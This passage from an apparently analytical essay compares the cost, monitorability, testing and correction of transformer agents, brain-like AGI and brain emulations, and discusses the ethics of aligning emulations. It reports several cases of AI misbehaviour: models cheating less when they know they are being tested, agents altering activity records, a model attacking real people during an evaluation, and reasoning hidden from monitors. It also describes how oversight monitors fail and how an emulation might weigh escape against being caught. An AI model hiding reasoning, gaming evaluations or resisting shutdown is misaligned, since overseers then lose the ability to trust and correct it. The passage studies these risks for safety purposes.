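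3.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes / (80 × 10⁹ bytes per chip) ≈ 44,000

which the memo rounds to 40,000. Its central figure of 20,000 assumes that developers can delete enough of the weakest synapses to reduce the total to about 2 petabytes. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation, so the central estimate might describe a damaged copy.

All three estimates also assume software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Cortical neurons fire about 1 to 5 times a second, but a conventional simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, so nearly all of those updates do nothing.

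At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation runs on them at human speed, each hour of its thought costs $40,000. At five times human speed, each hour of thought costs $8,000.

| Estimate | Chips | Cost per hour of computing | Cost per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000–$20,000 |
| Central | 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000–$40,000 |
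| Pessimistic | 40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000–$80,000 |

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour according to the memo, so the central estimate is 40 to 200 times that. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips.

The limit of about five times human speed comes from the simulation's time steps, which each represent 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds to complete each step. Calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the synapses and for communication between chips. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds per step, which isn't enough for the neurons alone.

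Even five times may be optimistic. The largest attempt so far, which Schons describes, simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of real-time speed. It had only about 600 synapses per neuron, and its designers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan.

This weakens Salamon's argument about lead time. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give each emulation 20 years to think, not 4,000. Running one emulation for those four years would cost about $1.4 billion at the central estimate. A government might pay that for a handful of exceptional people, but not for a large research workforce.

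### What the memo's conclusion depends on

The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely to matter during the transition to AGI. Its cost comparison with human workers supports this less than it seems to, because it uses today's chip prices for a technology that may not exist until the late 2040s. If the price of computing halved every three years, it would fall 128-fold in 21 years. By the central estimate, an emulation running at five times human speed would then cost about $310 per hour, or roughly $60 for each hour's worth of human thought, which is less than a senior professional costs now.

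AI would presumably get cheaper too, so the cost comparison with AI would hold for longer. But that comparison matters only for work that people would trust an AI to do. Salamon wants emulations to help make AGI safe, and an untrustworthy AI would be a poor replacement for them however cheap it was.

The conclusion depends more on whether AGI or human emulation comes first. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before a human emulation. In that case, emulations couldn't help design the first AGI. They could help with later, more powerful systems, but only if developers held off on improving AI while the emulations caught up.

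AI could shorten the wait, and it has already reduced the labour needed to check neuron tracing. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that this checking would cost $7 to $21 billion in human labour for a complete mouse connectome. Google's PATHFINDER software has since cut that labour about 80-fold. With this and two other advances, Schons now thinks the whole mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. But Schons doubts that AI will speed up every stage this much, because many stages depend on chemistry and on handling fragile tissue.

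The memo's view of what would happen after AGI is similar. Its timeline is 3 to 12 months for functionalization, 2 to 4 for testing on mice, and another 2 to 4 for the human scan, or 7 to 20 months in total. Faster neuroscience would lead to emulation before AGI only if specialised AI tools sped up brain research much more than they sped up AI research. If AGI did the work, spillover would matter less, since the dangerous abilities would already exist, but people would have to trust the AGI to build the emulation properly. Salamon mentions a version of this in which a partly controlled AGI produces emulations that help to build a more advanced AGI.

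A long pause in AI development could also give emulations time to arrive. The memo considers a pause that begins when AI is already capable enough to help finish an emulation in T months. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, then finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance that emulations arrive before it collapses by about

hΔe^(−hT)

The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save only about 0.3 months. With T = 12, the benefit is at most 0.3/(12 × 2.718), or about 0.9 percentage points, which occurs when h = 1/12. The memo uses 0.3 points as a more realistic figure. It then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful, a 10 percent chance that world politics would allow the pause, and a 10-point reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrived in time. Multiplying these four figures, all of which are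 guesses, gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million.

If a pause began before AGI, researchers would lack the AI systems that make a 12-month schedule possible. If such a pause began in 2030 and had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting 18 years, until Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. If early investment brought that date forward by three years, its chance of lasting until then would rise to about 46 percent, a much larger benefit than the memo's.

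But a pause of this kind would also make spillover more dangerous. A discovery about how the cortex learns could give someone a new way to build AGI, perhaps with so little computing power that inspectors wouldn't notice. This is why the essay's author regards emulation research as a form of AGI research. Governments could ban work on the cortex's learning rules and still allow the mapping that Byrnes favours. But nobody could finish a working human emulation under that ban, because functionalization requires those rules.

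## How people could monitor, test and stop each kind of system

Pauses and bans can only delay these systems. Once developers have built one, people need to follow its reasoning, test it before they rely on it, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it if correction fails. A transformer agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks, is easier to follow than a brain because it does much of its reasoning in writing.

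### Written reasoning

Before acting, a typical agent writes out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. This text is part of the computation. Inside a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a model with 36 layers can perform only 36 layers' worth of successive steps per token. It has to write a token and read it again to bring a result from its last layer back to its first. A long enough calculation must therefore pass through the text, where people can see it.

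The monitor is often another AI model. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how well they work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

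Actions alone can be ambiguous. If an agent deletes a log file, it may be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, and its reasoning may show which. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the chain of thought the most informative signal that monitors currently have. It argues that watching only actions provides a minimum of oversight, for tasks where a harmful act is obvious.

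But a model's written reasoning may leave out some of the steps it used to reach an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended reading this reasoning but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that developers' later decisions could make the method less useful.

### How reliable the record is

Some earlier results were encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning hadn't materially reduced monitorability at the scale it tested. Developers could choose a smaller model that reasons for longer. It would match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but would cost more to run. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported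 that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which is another reason to trust the text.

By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had concluded that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

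One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model may therefore be able to plan a harmful act that takes only a little reasoning without writing any of that reasoning down, but it would probably still have to write out its reasoning for a plan that needs days of work. Mathematics is only a rough guide to other kinds of reasoning.

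Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, but that their reasoning in those cases remained transparent.

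OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over what it wrote. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier OpenAI study, because the new one measured two imperfect proxies for monitorability, not how often monitors caught misbehaviour. But OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

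A model can be harder to monitor without being more dangerous. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) notes that models may be getting safer even as monitoring gets harder. Overseers would have less evidence of this, especially when the models' actions look innocent. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior.

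### Reasoning without words

Some new transformer designs can reason without writing, by feeding an internal vector back into the network instead of first turning it into a word. This is called latent reasoning. One written token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. The model can therefore pass much more information from one step to the next, but a monitor has no words to read. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. If they do, overseers will lose written reasoning, one of their strongest sources of evidence, and will have to rely more on actions and internal activity. According to *Loss of Oversight*, developers have started to use linear probes to read internal activity in some products,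 but more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical uses.

Brains can also carry out a long train of thought without putting it into words, because their activity loops back to the same neurons. A brain-like AGI or an emulation would therefore lack the written steps that make a transformer's long calculations visible.

People talk to themselves silently, and operators might recover similar inner speech from a brain-like system's activity. But inner speech covers only part of thought. A driver brakes for a child without first forming a sentence, and a chess player may see a good move before being able to explain it.

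A brain decoder might reveal more. To build one, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person hears or says known words, then train a program to predict the words from the activity. An emulation would be an ideal subject because operators could record every neuron. But the program needs examples with known answers. Operators would know which words they played to the emulation, but to label its private intentions they might have to rely on its own account, which could be false. Like a linear probe, the decoder might also detect information that the brain never uses. Each emulated person would need a separate decoder, which would gradually become less accurate as the emulation kept learning.

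False alarms would be hard to check. Suppose an emulation has 10,000 decodable thoughts a day and one is a plan to escape. If the decoder catches that plan but also flags 1 percent of the harmless thoughts, operators will get about 101 alarms, 100 of them false. Monitors of written reasoning also raise false alarms, but a person can check those by reading the flagged passage. A person checking a decoder's alarm would have only neural activity to examine.

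### When a system suspects a test

Developers test a system by putting it in situations where it could misbehave. The results are misleading if the system recognises the tests and acts differently in them. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

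A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model is being tested. Anthropic looked for a link between awareness and behaviour in the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. However, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

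A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task that tempted it to do so, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same statement, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. A developer who always included the statement would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

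A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

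At first, it might be easier to keep a brain-like AGI unaware that it is being tested. The text used to train language models includes descriptions of AI testing, whereas developers could raise a brain-like AGI in a simulated world that contained nothing about AI laboratories. But it would have to learn about the real world before it could do much useful work there, and the developers would then need to test it again.

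### Testing an emulated person in secret

Operators would control everything an emulated person saw and heard. They could restore a saved state after every test, so the person would not remember earlier tests. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind testing Emma this way. Emma is an emulation that combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers. OpenMind regularly erases her memory and repeatedly makes her believe she has escaped into the real world, then offers her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies.

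Operators could more easily hide from an emulated person that a particular situation is a test than hide that they run tests at all. Someone who volunteers for a brain scan knows about emulation, and the last thing they remember might be preparing for the scan. Afterwards, they would have reason to suspect that even an ordinary bedroom was simulated, and more reason to suspect that an unguarded way out was a test. Operators could erase what the person knows about emulation, but then they would be testing a slightly different mind from the one they planned to use.

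Lasting doubt about whether it is being tested could keep an emulation from misbehaving. Suppose it would gain 9 units by taking a real chance to escape and lose 1 if the chance was a test. It would hold back only if it thought a test was more than 90 percent likely, because at 90 percent the expected gain and loss are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the loss were also 9, anything above 50 percent would be enough. Bradley and Saad mention that a company might deliberately keep up this doubt after release. But the emulation's good behavior might then show only that it was cautious, and its operators would learn little about what it would do once it was sure it wasn't being tested.

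### Correcting and stopping

Developers can correct a transformer by retraining it, changing its instructions or returning to an earlier version. Retraining can have side effects, but developers can check for them by running the same tests on the old and new models before releasing the new one.

Changing a brain-like AGI's reward function would not immediately change what it had learned to value. The coin-fetching robot would keep returning to the coin's room after its programmer moved the reward to the glasses, unless it sometimes explored. The programmer could fix this by resetting one number, but in a brain-like AGI the same preference might depend on millions of connections. A capable system might also resist the change because it would judge the change by its existing values.

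An emulation's operators could alter its connections, but they would need to know which ones to change, and the same connections may support both a dangerous habit and a useful skill. It would be safer to use methods that already work on people, such as explaining a mistake or agreeing on new rules, but these depend on the emulation's cooperation.

Halting the program stops any of these systems if it runs on digital hardware and no copies are running elsewhere. Acting in time is harder, because a fast emulation could do a lot while an overseer examined an alarm. Automatic safeguards are faster. AISI's examples are blocking a suspicious output, undoing it, or making the system generate another. But some outputs are irreversible, such as an email that someone has already read.

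Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. Designers of a brain-like AGI could leave out the fear of death, but the system would still have this reason. A brain emulation would probably fear death as well.

### When safety measures would wrong someone

Switching off an emulated person might be killing someone. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that aligning a system can conflict with treating it well if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. In a preprint of the paper, they assume that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has such interests.

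Bradley and Saad argue that, to align a system, developers may confine it, watch it constantly, deceive it in tests, change its goals and delete versions that fail. Each of these would seriously wrong an innocent human, and an emulation with human mental abilities seems to have a similar claim to protection. But releasing it without such checks could endanger everyone else. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that this is impossible.

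They find ten wrongs in Emma's case. Besides the five already mentioned, OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, makes her suffer, has her work without pay or free consent, limits her abilities and gives her no political rights.

The argument doesn't depend on the story's extravagant scale, because it can be wrong to deceive or delete even one person. At one stage, Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in just under two calendar years. If emulations can run at no more than five times human speed, as the sceptical memo on emulation estimates, this would take about a million copies running at once, or 20 billion chips by the memo's central estimate.

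### Pausing, copying, editing and deleting

Pausing is probably the mildest of these measures, though a pause that nobody ends is hard to distinguish from deletion. An emulation wouldn't feel the time pass, much as a patient doesn't under general anaesthetic. An hour's pause to check an alarm would do it little harm, but a ten-year pause would deprive it of ten years with its family and friends.

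Copying takes nothing from the original, but it creates another person whom the operators could wrong. If they make a copy to solve one problem and plan to delete it afterwards, they know about the harm in advance. Deletion may be more serious the longer the copy has lived. Deleting a copy after an hour might amount to one person losing an hour of memory, if the saved state survives. After ten years, the copy has relationships and plans of its own, and deleting it looks much more like killing. Bradley and Saad accept that someone might survive some kinds of memory erasure, but argue that OpenMind deletes entire copies and leaves nothing of those people. Someone who expected to live on as another copy, like some of the volunteers Shulman imagines, might disagree.

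Editing a system makes its consent harder to judge. When Emma starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. It could also edit her until she approved of the edits, but Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent that results from earlier deception and brainwashing. Operators would get a more meaningful answer by asking a copy saved before the edit. People already choose to alter their minds with antidepressants, so an edit might not wrong someone who understood and wanted it beforehand.

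OpenMind could justify deletion as self-defence. Bradley and Saad reply that many early versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that killing a later one for what it might do would be like assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could cause a catastrophe. They add that the company created the danger. Their reply is convincing as long as a pause would protect people just as well, but it is weaker if an emulation is already attacking people and its operators can stop it only by destroying it.

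### Replies to the argument

OpenMind might argue that Emma's life is good overall and that she wouldn't exist without the testing. It could also give her extra pleasure to make up for the harm, but Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since many people buy cheap meat even when they could buy meat from animals that lived better. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague still wrongs her, even after supporting her pay rise. A happy life for the final Emma would not compensate the versions that OpenMind destroyed.

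The company might also argue that if it slowed down to treat Emma well, a less careful rival would win the market. That could be true, but every company could make the same argument, so it is a better reason for rules that bind all of them than for letting any one of them mistreat an emulation.

Advance consent is more promising for copies of particular people. Before the scan, a volunteer could agree to secret tests, constant monitoring and pauses, much as people accept background checks and restrictions when they take sensitive government jobs. But employees can resign, while an emulation that changed its mind might have no other computer to run on. Nobody could have given this consent for Emma, because she isn't a copy of any one volunteer.

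Developers could avoid the conflict by building only systems that are very unlikely to have moral status. Bradley and Saad call this the most obvious solution but think it may be unrealistic. They also apply their argument to future language models. An emulation would have a stronger claim to moral status than a transformer because it reproduces the workings of a human brain. A brain-like AGI is harder to judge, but if its reward function includes something like pain, correcting it with negative rewards might make it suffer.

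Good treatment could also make an emulation safer, because fair working conditions and the right to refuse a task would give it less reason to rebel. But an emulation with real privacy would be harder to monitor, and operators who promised never to deceive it would have to give up secret tests. Operators would have to rely more on the safeguards people use with one another, such as contracts, courts and rules that stop any one party from holding too much power.
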